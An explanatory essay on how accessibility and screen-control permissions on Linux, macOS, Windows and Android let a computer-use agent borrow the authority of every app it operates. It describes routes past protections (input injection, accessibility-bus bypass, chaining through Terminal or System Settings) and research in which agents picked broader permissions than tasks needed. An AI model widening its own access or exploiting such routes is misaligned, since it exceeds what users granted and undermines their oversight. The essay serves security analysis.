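### X11 and Wayland on Linux

In X11, which dates from 1987, a central program called the X server draws the screen and collects input, and every application connects to it as a client. Any client can list all windows, copy what they show, and read what the user types in another application. It can also generate clicks and key presses through XTEST, an extension originally meant for automated testing. A small tool called xdotool lets anyone do this from the command line.

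X11 has no equivalent of integrity levels. If the user has opened a terminal with root (administrator) rights, another client can type into it, because the X server treats it like any other window. Windows worked roughly the same way before Vista. An X11 extension from the 1990s can mark some clients as untrusted and restrict them, but desktops never adopted it widely, partly because many applications don't work properly under it.

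Wayland removes these abilities from the basic protocol. The compositor, the program that combines all the windows into one picture, also distributes input, and it sends key presses only to the focused application. An application has no standard request for listing other applications' windows, copying their contents or sending them input. It also can't get the position of its own window on the screen.

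Programs can still get around Wayland's restrictions. Most Wayland desktops can run older X11 applications through a compatibility server called Xwayland, and those applications can watch one another. Some compositors, including Sway, offer protocols for screen capture and virtual keyboards, which an ordinary program may be able to use without a permission prompt. A program can also create a virtual keyboard in the Linux kernel, and the compositor treats its key presses as real, but this usually requires administrator rights or a change to the system's configuration.

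The large Linux desktops have been dropping X11. GNOME disabled its X11 session by default in version 49, in September 2025, then removed the session's code in version 50, the spring 2026 release. KDE announced in November 2025 that version 6.8 of its Plasma desktop would support only Wayland sessions. Xfce and Cinnamon still considered their Wayland support experimental at that time, so which windows an agent can operate on Linux can depend on the desktop its user installed.

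### Asking through a portal

An agent on a Wayland desktop can ask for access through a desktop portal, a service that passes an application's request to the desktop, which then shows the user its own dialog. The two relevant portals are ScreenCast and RemoteDesktop.

With ScreenCast, the application opens a session and specifies whether to capture a whole monitor or a window. The user picks one in the dialog, and the application receives video of that choice only, much as it would from the window picker on a Mac. With RemoteDesktop, the application requests access to the keyboard, the pointer or a touchscreen. If the user approves, it can send synthetic input until the session ends. An application can combine the two, and it can request a token that restores the session later. The permission then lasts until the application closes or the user revokes it, depending on what the application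 requested and what the user accepted.

This improves on X11, since the user at least learns that a program has requested control of her computer. But it isn't a per-app grant, which would name the applications the agent may operate. Suppose she shares only her spreadsheet window with an agent and also lets it use the keyboard. The agent can see only the spreadsheet, but its key presses go to whichever window has the focus. If a chat window takes the focus while the agent is typing, figures meant for the spreadsheet go into the chat.

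### The accessibility bus

Linux desktops have a separate system for assistive technology, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface (AT-SPI). It does the same job as UI Automation on Windows, and GNOME's Orca screen reader depends on it. Its messages travel on a channel reserved for accessibility within D-Bus, a general system for communication between Linux programs. They don't pass through the compositor, so Wayland's restrictions don't apply to them.

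An ordinary program running under the user's account can generally connect to this accessibility bus without a prompt. It can then find the "Send" button in the mail program and call its press action, which sends the email to Maria. The program could also send the email with a synthetic click on that button, but it would normally have to ask for the user's permission first, through the RemoteDesktop portal.

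AT-SPI has limits for agents. Some applications don't build an accessibility tree until they detect that accessibility features are on, although a program can often turn that setting on itself. Wayland doesn't give applications their position on the screen, so an agent can't reliably get click locations from the tree and has to use the control's own actions instead. Under Wayland, AT-SPI also can't supply all the key presses that a screen reader needs for its commands. GNOME 48, released in March 2025, added a compositor interface that lets the Orca screen reader receive them.

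Flatpak, which distributes Linux applications in sandboxes, filters the accessibility bus so that an application can publish its own tree but normally can't read any other application's. An agent packaged with Flatpak would have to use the portals, while the same agent installed as an ordinary program could use AT-SPI freely.

The compositor could eventually also control which programs receive which applications' accessibility trees. In 2024, the developer Matt Campbell described a prototype called Newton, in which Wayland applications send their trees to the compositor, and the compositor passes them to assistive technology. Newton was still experimental, and Orca and the applications still relied on AT-SPI.

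A Mac user has to turn on an agent's all-or-nothing access herself, and she can later find the agent in a list. On Windows, an ordinary agent has nearly the same access as soon as it starts, without the user's approval, and there is no such list. A Windows user's practical options are to trust the agent's own settings, run it somewhere else or uninstall it. A per-app limit is also harder to introduce on Windows than on macOS, because Microsoft would have to start refusing access to programs that have never had to ask for it, whereas Apple can divide a permission that programs already request.

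## Why does control of the screen reach past other protections?

An agent without permission to open a user's files can still email one to a stranger if it can operate the user's mail program. It clicks the attachment button, picks the file in the dialog and clicks "Send". The mail program opens the file and sends it, using the file access the user gave that program.

Much the same can happen in almost any application, for three reasons:

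1. Applications hold authority of their own, such as access to files, online accounts and signed-in sessions.
2. They use that authority when someone operates their controls.
3. They usually can't tell synthetic input from a person's.

If all three are true, a program that can operate every application can use the combined authority of all of them.

Authority is broader than permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines authority as the resources someone may reach and the effects they may produce, and a permission as a rule that allows one specific operation. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that a permission names an interface, while an effect "names a consequence". The privacy settings on a Mac list permissions, and the example agent's single entry there doesn't mention her tax return.

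### How an agent borrows authority

A desktop computer holds far more than any one task needs. *TClone* (2026), which describes a way to copy a running desktop so that agents can try several approaches at once, notes that an agent often inherits the user's browser cookies, keys for remote servers, access tokens and personal files. In its measurements of tasks such as browsing and coding, people and agents used only about a quarter of the available system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system) and a far smaller share of the files.

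*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) makes the same point with the card game Solitaire. The game only needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and save the score in one file. If it had no other authority, a corrupted copy would be only a nuisance. A computer-use agent is much harder to confine this way, because its job is to operate other programs.

Those other programs then act as confused deputies. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, was allowed to write in its own folder to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission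 to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they gave the compiler permission to write in that folder, because the compiler then had authority from two sources and couldn't separate them. A mail program has a similar problem. Its "Send" button uses the account of whoever set the program up, on the assumption that anyone who can press the button may use the account. That was reasonable when only the user, or a screen reader carrying out her commands, pressed the button. Giving an agent control of the screen breaks the assumption, even though the mail program's code stays the same.

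The mail program would have trouble checking who pressed the button, because synthetic key presses generally arrive through the same channel as real ones. Windows marks synthetic key presses with a flag that some programs can inspect, and makers of online games use it to catch cheats, but most applications don't check it. When a program calls a button's press action, the application may be able to detect that the request came through the accessibility API, but it can't determine whether a person wanted it. An application that refused all such input would also shut out a user who dictates her email. In the macOS 27.3 beta, the Accessibility settings still warn that apps can "control apps as if they were you", as Tsai notes.

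macOS relies on the same assumption when it takes a choice in the Open dialog as the user's intent. If an agent operates the dialog, its choice looks like hers. This is how the agent in the first example could attach a file that it had no permission to open.

### The formula for effective authority

An agent's effective authority is its own permissions together with those of every app it can operate, and of every app those can operate in turn:

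```
A(x) = own(x) ∪ A(y1) ∪ A(y2) ∪ ...

A(x)           the effective authority of program x
own(x)         what x can do with its own permissions, files and accounts
y1, y2, ...    every app that x can operate
∪              combined, with each effect counted once
```

An agent's reach includes every app it can operate, every app those apps can operate, and so on until no new ones turn up.

Because the formula combines sets, an agent can still cause an effect as long as one route to it remains. If an agent can send email from an account through both a mail program and a webmail page, taking away the mail program doesn't stop it from sending email from that account. *Access Control for Agentic AI* likewise counts each effect of an agent's plan once, however many steps could cause it.

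An agent that can operate one app can also reach other apps that the first app has permission to control. If a user once let Terminal control Mail through the Automation permission, an agent that can operate Terminal can reach Mail through it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar problem in chains of AI agents, where authority often passes from one agent to the next without being narrowed. When the agent's permission covers every app, this indirect route adds little on the Mac itself, since the agent can operate Mail directly. It matters much more when a user limits the agent to a few apps and one of them is Terminal.

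The formula above gives an upper limit because it counts only the connections between parts of a system, not how those parts behave. For example, a photo app may be able to erase its whole library but have no button that does so, or it may ask for a password first. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defines several such limits for small programs. Some depend only on connections, while others also account for behavior. The paper also distinguishes current authority from eventual authority, which a program could gain later.

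In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that earlier analyses wrongly "proved" that some systems couldn't enforce basic policies, such as taking access back, because they looked only at the arrangement of access rights and ignored program behaviour. For a Mac, the formula shows where to look for danger, but someone still has to check what each app will do when an agent operates it.

### Six apps on one Mac

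Suppose a woman wants an agent to file an expense claim. It has to take a photograph of a receipt from her photo library and upload it to her employer's website. The agent has no file permission of its own, but she has given it full control of her Mac. Up to macOS 27.2 that is the only kind of control she can give, and 27.3 still offers it as an option. She has six apps open:

| App | What the app holds | What the agent can do through it |
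| :- | :- | :- |
| Mail | Two accounts and ten years of messages | Read and delete messages, and send new ones in her name |
| Browser | Signed-in sessions on twelve sites, including her bank, her employer and her cloud storage | Act as her on all twelve, except where a site asks for another check |
| Photos | 30,000 pictures, one of them of her passport | View, share and delete them |
| Password manager | 140 passwords in a locked vault | Nothing until she unlocks it, then read the entries |
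| Terminal | Full Disk Access, and a key to her employer's server | Run commands on her files and on the server |
| System Settings | The Mac's configuration | Change many settings, and others once she enters her password |

The agent needs only one picture and one website for the claim, but control of the screen also gives it access to the other 29,999 pictures, eleven accounts the user didn't mean to involve, and four unrelated apps.

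Apple now describes full control in similar terms. According to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, published on 16 November 2026, a user of macOS 27.3 has to confirm five powers before granting it. The app will be able to:

- read, change, delete and export all her data
- view hidden and recently deleted photos
- browse websites as her
- control the Mac, its apps and its settings
- monitor everything she does

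The first three also appear, word for word, in the list for Full Disk Access. Apple evidently thinks an agent that controls the apps can reach much the same data as one with direct access to the disk. Monitoring doesn't depend on an app, because the permission itself lets the agent watch the screen and keyboard.

Full control doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, although Tsai found that the new prompt looks as if it grants both. An app with full control can still reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. On this woman's Mac the difference hardly matters, because Terminal has Full Disk Access and the agent can type into Terminal. If she took that access away from Terminal, the agent could probably no longer reach data that none of her apps displays, such as files in another person's account on the same Mac, but it could still reach her mail and photographs.

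### Why the browser, the terminal and the settings app matter most

An agent that controls Photos mainly gains access to the user's photographs, while one that controls the browser can use her accounts on other companies' computers, where macOS permissions don't apply. Her bank's website, for example, will probably treat a request from her signed-in browser as her own.

The agent can do this without seeing her passwords or the cookies that keep her signed in. *SUDP* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to use secrets without holding them, treats authority as reusable if it lets someone cause more than one operation at a service. By that definition, an agent operating her browser has reusable authority at twelve sites for as long as the sessions last. It may also reach sites where she is signed out, because many send password-reset links by email and the agent can open her mail.

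An agent that controls the screen can bypass a rule about files. A developer quoted by Tsai found that macOS 27 now stops Terminal from opening the folder where Firefox keeps the user's profile, which includes her cookies. That makes it harder for a malicious command to steal her sessions. But an agent that operates Firefox's window can use those sessions without opening the folder, because Firefox is already using the cookies. The protection also covers only apps on a list Apple chose, and the same developer could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager, from Terminal.

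Terminal matters because it can run almost any program on the Mac, usually with Terminal's own privacy permissions, and can undo limits placed on other apps. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that guarding a dialog does little if a command can produce the same effect. On this woman's Mac, her employer's server key also lets the agent reach a second computer, which may hold other people's data.

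System Settings can change the authority of other apps. An agent that operates Mail gets the authority Mail already has, but an agent that operates System Settings could grant new authority to Mail or to itself. Doing so changes own(x) and the list of apps that x can operate, so the sum must be recalculated.

An agent might widen its access this way even without an attacker. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three agents tasks that each required a single permission, and varied how the screen presented the choices. When several design cues favoured broader access, the agents completed 98–100% of the tasks but chose the minimum permission only 12–40% of the time. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Preselecting the minimum permission raised correct choices to 96%, but the agents then completed only 64% of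 the tasks.

On a Mac, a password check can keep a mistake like this from granting the most dangerous permissions. Apple makes the user enter her password before she can give an app full control or Full Disk Access. The agent can open the right page in System Settings and select an app, but then it has to wait for her to enter the password.

### Which protections stop the agent, and which delay it

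With several protections, one of the three premises doesn't hold. The first doesn't hold for a locked vault, because a well-designed password manager can't decrypt its data until the user supplies the password. The second doesn't hold when a payment requires a fingerprint check, because operating the controls is no longer enough. The third doesn't hold for some system dialogs, which block synthetic clicks.

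| Protection | Before the user authenticates | Afterwards |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Locked password vault | The agent can't read the entries | It can read them until the vault locks again |
| Signed-out account | The agent can't act there | It can act until the session ends |
| Locked screen | Most agents can't operate the apps | They can operate all of them |
| Password or fingerprint check for one action | The agent can't complete the action | That action goes ahead, and the next needs a new check |
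| Secure text entry | The agent can't read a password as she types it | No change |
| Secure desktop on Windows | The agent can't see or answer the prompt | No change, but the program she approved runs |
| Dialogs that refuse synthetic clicks | The agent can't click the button | No change, but her own click takes effect |
| Windows hidden from capture | Screenshots show a blank area | No change, but the accessibility tree may still contain the text |

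The vault, the signed-out account and the locked screen only delay the agent. Suppose the woman unlocks her password manager at 9 a.m. to sign in to her dentist's website. She needs one password, but unlocking the vault opens all 140, and the agent can read any of them until the vault locks again. At 8:55 the agent has no current authority over her passwords, but it has eventual authority because she unlocks the vault every day. Setting the vault to lock after a minute would help, but she would have to authenticate more often.

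The locked screen works similarly. By default, macOS locks the screen when the Mac sleeps or the screensaver starts, and unlocking it requires a password, a fingerprint or a paired Apple Watch, according to AppleVis' *A Guide to Information Security and Privacy on macOS*, written for blind and low-vision users. The lock is less of an obstacle for agents built to work on a locked Mac, such as OpenAI's Codex.

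On a Mac, a fingerprint check is mostly more convenient than a password, not more secure. AppleVis points out that a password can open anything Touch ID can, so the check protects against an agent only if the agent doesn't know the password. If a user keeps her login password in an ordinary note, the agent may read it there. A security key that she has to touch is better in this respect, because a password can't replace the touch unless the website offers one as a fallback.

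Checks on single actions are more useful than checks that unlock everything at once, and they work best when the person can see what she is approving. If her bank's phone app shows the amount and the recipient, she can refuse a payment she didn't start. A password prompt without those details is much weaker, because she may assume it is for whatever she was already doing.

Secure text entry still protects her after she signs in. While she types in a password field, macOS can withhold her keystrokes from other programs listening to the keyboard, and the accessibility tree normally doesn't reveal what she typed. Apple warns that an app with full control can capture "every keystroke" but doesn't mention this exception. The protection depends on the app using a proper password field, and it doesn't help if she clicks the button that displays the password. It also covers only what she types, so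 an agent that knows a password can usually enter it.

The secure desktop on Windows and the dialogs that block synthetic clicks are the firmest limits on an agent's actions, because the operating system enforces them without relying on applications. In 2017, macOS began blocking synthetic clicks on its approval for kernel extensions, which are add-ons to the core of the system, and it later protected some of its privacy prompts. However, in 2018 and 2019 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle reported ways to get synthetic clicks past these protections. The limits also cover very little of what people do on a computer, and no such dialog appears when an agent sends an email, deletes a photograph or reads a bank statement.

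An agent with accessibility permission may still be able to read the text in a window that is hidden from screenshots. Signal, a private messaging app, has hidden its window from screenshots by default on Windows 11 since 2025. That kind of setting applies to the image of the window. Screen readers need the text to read messages aloud, so it generally has to stay in the accessibility tree, where an agent may find it.

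### What an agent can learn without clicking

An agent that can only see the screen has much less authority than one that can operate it. It can't open the user's mail, and it sees only what the user or another program brings up. Over a working day, that still exposes a great deal, including private messages, the user's bank balance, a colleague's medical news, and notifications that appear while the user is doing something else. If the agent sends screenshots to a model on a company's servers, all of this also leaves the Mac.

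*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it, and that each step needs its own decision. An agent that relies on a remote model combines the two steps, because it has to send a screenshot to the model to work out what the screen shows.

Some information on the screen also lets anyone who has it act at a service. *SUDP* calls such material authority-bearing. A one-time code sent by text message qualifies for a few minutes, and a recovery code or an access token may qualify for years. An agent that can only watch the screen can't type the code, but whoever receives its screenshots might be able to use it somewhere else.

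An agent is more dangerous when it can both read the screen and act on it. Many Mac users have their text messages forwarded to the Mac, so a code meant to prove that the user has her phone appears on the same screen as the sign-in page. An agent with full control could read the code and enter it, so the code would not protect her from her own agent, though it would still protect her from a thief in another country. She can avoid this by turning off forwarding or using a security key.

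A Mac user can already let an agent see the screen without controlling it by granting Screen Recording, but Accessibility doesn't offer control without sight. When Apple announced that it would split the Accessibility permission, Tsai expected one half to cover reading and the other control, and was confused that both still mention control. A reading-only setting would suit an agent that summarises what is on the screen, but it wouldn't help the woman with the expense claim, because her agent has to click "Submit".

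## What happened when Android apps misused accessibility access?

Android malware has abused accessibility access for years, mainly to steal passwords and money. Android isolates apps from one another more strictly than macOS or Windows does, so a game normally can't read a banking app's window or press its buttons. AccessibilityService, Android's accessibility API, is the main exception, and criminals have worked hard to get users to turn it on. Google has tried to restrict it since 2017, mostly by limiting which apps can use it and much less by limiting what those apps can do with it.

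### What an accessibility service can do

An app's developer declares an accessibility service in the app's manifest, and the user has to turn it on in Settings. Android then shows a warning, and the service starts only after the user taps OK.

From then on, Android notifies the service of events in other apps. It learns when the user taps a control, when the focus moves and when a notification appears. It can also request the accessibility tree of the open window and act on the controls in it. To send the email to Maria from a phone, a service would make roughly these calls:

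```
EVENT OR CALL                               RESULT
onAccessibilityEvent(...)                   notice that the mail app has opened a window
getRootInActiveWindow()                     the top of the window's tree
findAccessibilityNodeInfosByText("Send")    the "Send" button
performAction(ACTION_CLICK)                 the mail app sends the message
performGlobalAction(GLOBAL_ACTION_HOME)     the phone returns to its home screen
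```

The last call is a global action, which works in any app. Other global actions open the list of recent apps, quick settings and the power menu, according to Google. A service can also perform gestures such as swipes, take screenshots and receive key presses.

Developers have to declare some of these abilities separately. Google has one attribute for reading window content, another for gestures and another for key presses. But users can't accept one and refuse the rest, because a single switch controls the whole service.

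The developer can also list the apps whose events the service will receive, change that list while the app is running, or leave it out. Android has therefore had something close to a per-app limit for years, but the user doesn't control it.

Accessibility access also lets apps bypass Android's other permissions. *A11y and Privacy don’t have to be mutually exclusive*, a 2021 study by Huang, Backes and Bugiel, gives the example of an app that has no permission to read the user's contacts. With an accessibility service, the app can read them off the screen whenever the user opens her contacts app.

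### Attacks in the laboratory

In *A11y Attacks*, Jang, Song and colleagues (2014) tested Android, Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10 and iOS 6 and described twelve attacks, eleven of them new. Android was the only one of the four that asked the user before a program could use the accessibility API, but it was still vulnerable. Once the user had turned on an accessibility service, it could change the phone's settings without their consent, including the setting that hid passwords from the service.

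Jang and colleagues argued that a safe system needs checks in three places. The assistive program should check that a command came from the user, the operating system should control which apps that program can operate, and each app should be able to refuse the program's input. They found missing or incomplete checks on all four systems. Android apps also had trouble refusing accessibility clicks, because those clicks ran the same function in the app as a finger tap.

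One recommendation was to split the permission into one for reading other apps and one for controlling them. The example given of an app that needs only to read was a screen reader, but that example doesn't work well because blind users also need their screen readers to press buttons. Android still has one switch for both reading and control.

If an attack uses only accessibility access, the user can see her phone opening menus and pressing buttons. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that malware can hide this activity with a second permission, which lets an app draw over other apps. The user sees a harmless picture while the malware works underneath. At the time, Android automatically granted this permission to apps from Google's Play Store.

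Fratantonio and colleagues tested the combination on 20 people. Their test app tricked each person into turning on its accessibility service, then installed a second app with every permission while a video played. The test app also captured the password when the person logged in to Facebook with a test account. Each person did the same tasks once with the attack and once without. None suspected an attack, and none could work out what had happened even after the researchers told them the app was malicious. Two noticed glitches during the login but didn't connect them with an attack.

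With only 20 participants, the result is compatible with up to about 14% of users noticing. People may also watch a test account less closely than their own. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only five participants could correctly describe an accessibility service, though eight said they knew what one was. A warning screen can't protect many people if three quarters of them don't understand the permission it describes.

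To fix this, Fratantonio and colleagues proposed that developers mark sensitive controls, such as a "Pay" button or a one-time code. Android would then stop other apps from drawing over the marked controls, clicking them or reading them, although password managers could still fill in text. This would also block screen readers, so the researchers proposed exempting apps signed by the maker of the system. A blind user who prefers another company's screen reader would still be unable to pay.

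Few apps used the protections Android already provided. *AccessiLeaks* found that just turning on an accessibility service left 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social media apps open to eavesdropping, which could expose logins and passwords.

### Why malware and screen readers look alike

Huang and colleagues found that giving accessibility access only to apps that ask for a reasonable amount of it, to prevent misuse, would exclude the wrong apps. They examined 95 apps containing 101 accessibility services, which they sorted into malware, tools for disabled people, and utilities such as password managers and automation apps.

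| | Malware | Utilities | Disability tools |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Services examined | 57 | 36 | 8 |
| Receive events from every app | 86% | 67% | 100% |
| Can read window content | 74% | 83% | 75% |
| Both | 60% | 56% | 75% |

The last column covers only eight services, so its percentages don't mean much. The pattern still makes sense, because a screen reader has to work in every app, while malware that targets one shopping app can request access to that app alone. A rule against broad requests would therefore affect screen readers more than this kind of malware.

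The functions that the apps called didn't distinguish malware from legitimate apps either. Malware that secretly installs software and an app that lets someone operate a phone by voice both read the screen and then press buttons. The difference was in the whole path from trigger to result. A screen reader sends text to the loudspeaker when the user touches a word, while eavesdropping malware sends text to a remote server without the user doing anything.

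Huang and colleagues built a version of Android that could enforce this difference. A developer divides an accessibility app into modules, and Android runs each one in its own sandbox with only the access it needs. The team converted TalkBack, Google's screen reader, this way. One module reads the text under the user's finger, and another can only speak. The rest of the app passes the text between them as a sealed reference that it can't open, so it can't send the text to a server.

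They also converted EVA Facial Mouse, which lets people click by moving their heads. The module that clicks no longer receives the text on the buttons, so malware in its place couldn't use that text to choose what to click.

The conversion changed more than 3,000 of TalkBack's roughly 27,000 lines of code. The sandboxes added about 8 milliseconds to a spoken response and 14 milliseconds to a head-controlled click, too little to notice.

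The design would provide much less protection with an AI agent that relies on a model on a company's server. Huang and colleagues' system couldn't control information once it left the phone, and they doubted that it could tell an app that automates taps from malware that does the same. A policy loose enough to allow a general agent would also allow a lot of banking malware.

### Malware on real phones

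Huang and colleagues found an accessibility service in 55 (9%) of the 608 Android malware samples they collected from public repositories. The samples weren't chosen at random, so this is only a rough guide to how common the technique was around 2020. Some samples carried out bank fraud by typing into apps and pressing their buttons. Others showed fake login pages, granted themselves permissions or kept the user from removing them.

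Newer malware gives attackers even more control. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes two malware families the security company saw in December 2025. DroidLock uses the accessibility service to steal personal data before demanding a ransom, and Albiriox uses it to install itself and let an attacker operate the phone remotely. In early 2026, one of the company's researchers found another program of this kind posing as a Google security page.

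Such a remote operator has much the same access as an AI agent on a Mac and can use any app the victim is signed in to.

### Google's restrictions, in order

Ramel (2017), in *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps*, reported that Google had threatened to remove apps that used Android's accessibility service for anything except helping disabled people, but paused the plan after hearing about other legitimate uses. This was Google's first such threat, and it introduced lasting measures later.

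| Measure | Start | What it limits |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Accessibility-tool declaration | November 2021 | Which Play Store apps get the access, and what they must tell users |
| Block on side-loaded apps | Android 13, August 2022 | Which apps can get the access |
| Sensitive views | Android 14, October 2023 | What apps other than accessibility tools can read and operate |
| Explicit ban on autonomous planning | January 2026 | What Play Store apps may do with the access |
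| Advanced Protection rule | Android 17, 2026 | Which apps can get the access while the mode is on |

Since 3 November 2021, developers of Play Store apps built for Android 12 have had to declare why they use Android's accessibility service and wait for approval. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves the label "accessibility tool" for apps whose main purpose is to help disabled people, such as screen readers and switch controls. Antivirus programs, password managers, automation tools and assistants don't qualify. They can still use the service, but they must explain in the app what data they collect through it and get the user's consent.

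Google judges an app by its main purpose, so a voice assistant for the general public doesn't qualify as an accessibility tool even if it helps some people who can't use their hands. Two apps with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules.

Malware often comes from outside the Play Store and so doesn't go through Google's review. According to Esper, a device-management company, Android 13 therefore made it harder to turn on accessibility services in side-loaded apps, such as those installed from a website or a message. Users can still lift the restriction on the app's settings page, so a scammer could call, claim to be from the user's bank and talk them through the steps.

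Android 14 let developers mark parts of their apps as sensitive, so that only services labelled as accessibility tools can read or operate them. If a bank's app marks the balance as sensitive, a blind customer's screen reader can still read it aloud, but a password manager can't read it. Fratantonio and colleagues had proposed a similar protection six years before Android 14, but theirs would have allowed access only to accessibility tools from the system's maker. Guardsquare, a mobile security company, recommends the Android 14 feature as a defence against malicious services.

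The marking works only if developers use it and the label is accurate. Google reviews the label for Play Store apps, but an app from elsewhere may carry it without passing that review.

Google addressed AI agents in an October 2025 policy update that took effect on 28 January 2026. In its *Preview* of the change, Google presents it as a clarification of existing rules. An app may not use the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It may still run a fixed script written by a person, such as one that mutes the phone whenever a certain app opens. Verified accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous function serves disabled users. Developers must also use a narrower interface wherever one would work, which could include functions that other apps publish for agents to call.

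Google Play's rules forbid an agent like those Anthropic and OpenAI offer on the Mac from operating other apps through AccessibilityService, unless its core purpose is to assist disabled people. But a permitted automation app has the same technical access as the forbidden agent, so Android wouldn't stop its developer from adding a language model that chooses the next tap. Google would have to notice the change and remove the app.

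The newest restriction applies only to people who turn on Advanced Protection, a mode that gives stronger security at the expense of some features. In the second beta of Android 17, the mode blocks every app that isn't an accessibility tool from using the accessibility service, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the mode also blocks users from installing apps from unknown sources. This makes it harder for attackers to get falsely labeled malware onto a device.

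Of the five measures, only the marking of sensitive views reduces how much access an app gets. The other four restrict which apps can have access, for what purpose, or on which phones. They probably keep out many bad apps, but any that get through still receive nearly full access, as does an attacker who takes over an approved app. Google could hardly have relied only on reducing access, because screen readers need so much of it. But it could have let users choose which apps a password manager or automation tool may operate, and it hasn't.

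### The phone that didn't need to ask

Google's rules for accessibility services don't cover an agent that a phone's maker builds into the operating system. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with an agent based on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. If a user asked for a milk tea, the agent would open a delivery app, choose a shop and fill in the order, then leave the user to confirm the payment.

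The agent used INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission for sending taps and key presses to any app, which ordinary apps can't obtain. 虎嗅's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Chinese business site, compares the agent to a butler with a master key. Because the agent was part of the system, its developers didn't have to get Android to treat it as an accessibility tool.

*突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026) reports that other companies' apps reacted within a day. On 2 December, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, began logging out some people who had used the agent in it. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that existing security controls might have been responsible. ByteDance switched off the agent's control of WeChat on 3 December. Users then reported login trouble and extra checks that they were human in the shopping app Taobao, and some banking apps displayed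 risk warnings. On 5 December, ByteDance restricted the agent in finance apps, games, and apps that pay users for activity such as watching advertisements.

The apps could not revoke the agent's INJECT_EVENTS permission, but they could refuse to serve the person using the agent. As a result, a security check meant to stop fraudsters locked customers out of their own accounts.

### Letting apps refuse

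ByteDance tried a different approach in September 2026 with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which it published alongside a consumer version of the agent. Developers can use SAEP to declare whether the agent may operate an app, down to single pages and actions. For example, a shop could let the agent search but not pay, or tap but not take screenshots. None of the desktop systems described so far gives users such detailed control.

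The rules came with a 30-day notice period from 14 September, during which the agent used other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. Owners of the first phone could no longer use it to order taxis or food. In *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, 闫 (2026) quotes some who said they had got out of the habit of ordering by hand. After the notice period, ByteDance would treat silence as consent, though developers could still refuse later.

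Many apps rejected the Doubao phone. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 65 apps from Tencent's group, 23 from Alibaba's, 14 from that of the video company Kuaishou and 11 from that of the delivery company Meituan. The list also included two large banks, the three national telecom operators and the AI app DeepSeek. 符 counted 155 refusals in all.

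The published list gives no reasons. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, suggests two: nobody has settled who is responsible if malware infects an agent or private data leaks, and app makers would have to give another company's AI some control over their customer relationships, core data and user traffic. Both motives are probably real. Tencent and Alibaba are building their own agents, so security is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a bank would have good reason to refuse even without a competing product.

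CCTV compares SAEP to robots.txt, a file that websites use to list what search engines may copy. The comparison is apt because both rely on voluntary compliance. SAEP limits what ByteDance promises to do, but ByteDance's agent still holds the INJECT_EVENTS permission for the whole phone. WeChat's refusal therefore gives no technical protection if the agent has a fault or an attacker gains control of it.

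It also gives the choice to developers, so a user who wants the agent to answer her WeChat messages can't overrule Tencent. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether an agent should need the app's permission. Some courts have required "dual authorisation", from the user and the platform, when one company collects data from another's service. 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a legal argument in a business newspaper, argues that those rulings concerned particular disputes and that the user's consent should normally be enough. Otherwise, it reasons, a user could lawfully tap a search button herself but not have her agent tap it for her.

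The argument relies on a 2025 revision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids companies from obtaining another company's data by fraud, by coercion, or by avoiding or breaking technical protections. The revision doesn't mention the platform's consent. But it could still be used against an agent that kept working in an app after the app had tried to block it, since that looks a lot like avoiding a technical protection.

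According to 虎嗅, a group of companies including the bank ICBC, the card network UnionPay, Huawei, Tencent's cloud business and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has issued a security standard for agents. It bars them from automatically reading or operating a finance app's screens unless the financial institution has authorised it. The rule applies whether the agent uses an accessibility service or a system permission. However, industry-group standards in China are generally voluntary, and Android currently enforces neither this one nor SAEP. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CCTV that SAEP would also need guidance from regulators before it could become an industry standard.

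## What changes when an AI agent holds the permission?

Most programs with accessibility access use only a small part of it, because their code limits what they do. A program that arranges windows could read the user's email, but its developer never wrote the code to do so. A computer-use agent has no comparable limit, because its software carries out whatever action the model returns, and that action depends partly on text on the screen.

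### Four programs with the same access

Suppose a screen reader, a window manager, a recorded macro, and a computer-use agent all have full accessibility access to the same computer. The window manager moves and resizes windows when the user presses a shortcut. The macro is a fixed series of clicks and key presses that the user plays back.

| Program | Who chooses the next action? | Can outside text change it? | Where do the screen contents go? | Is anyone watching? |
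| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Screen reader | The user | No, though it may mislead her | To her ears or braille display | Yes, she follows every step |
| Window manager | The user | No | Nowhere, as it mainly needs window positions | Yes, she sees the window move |
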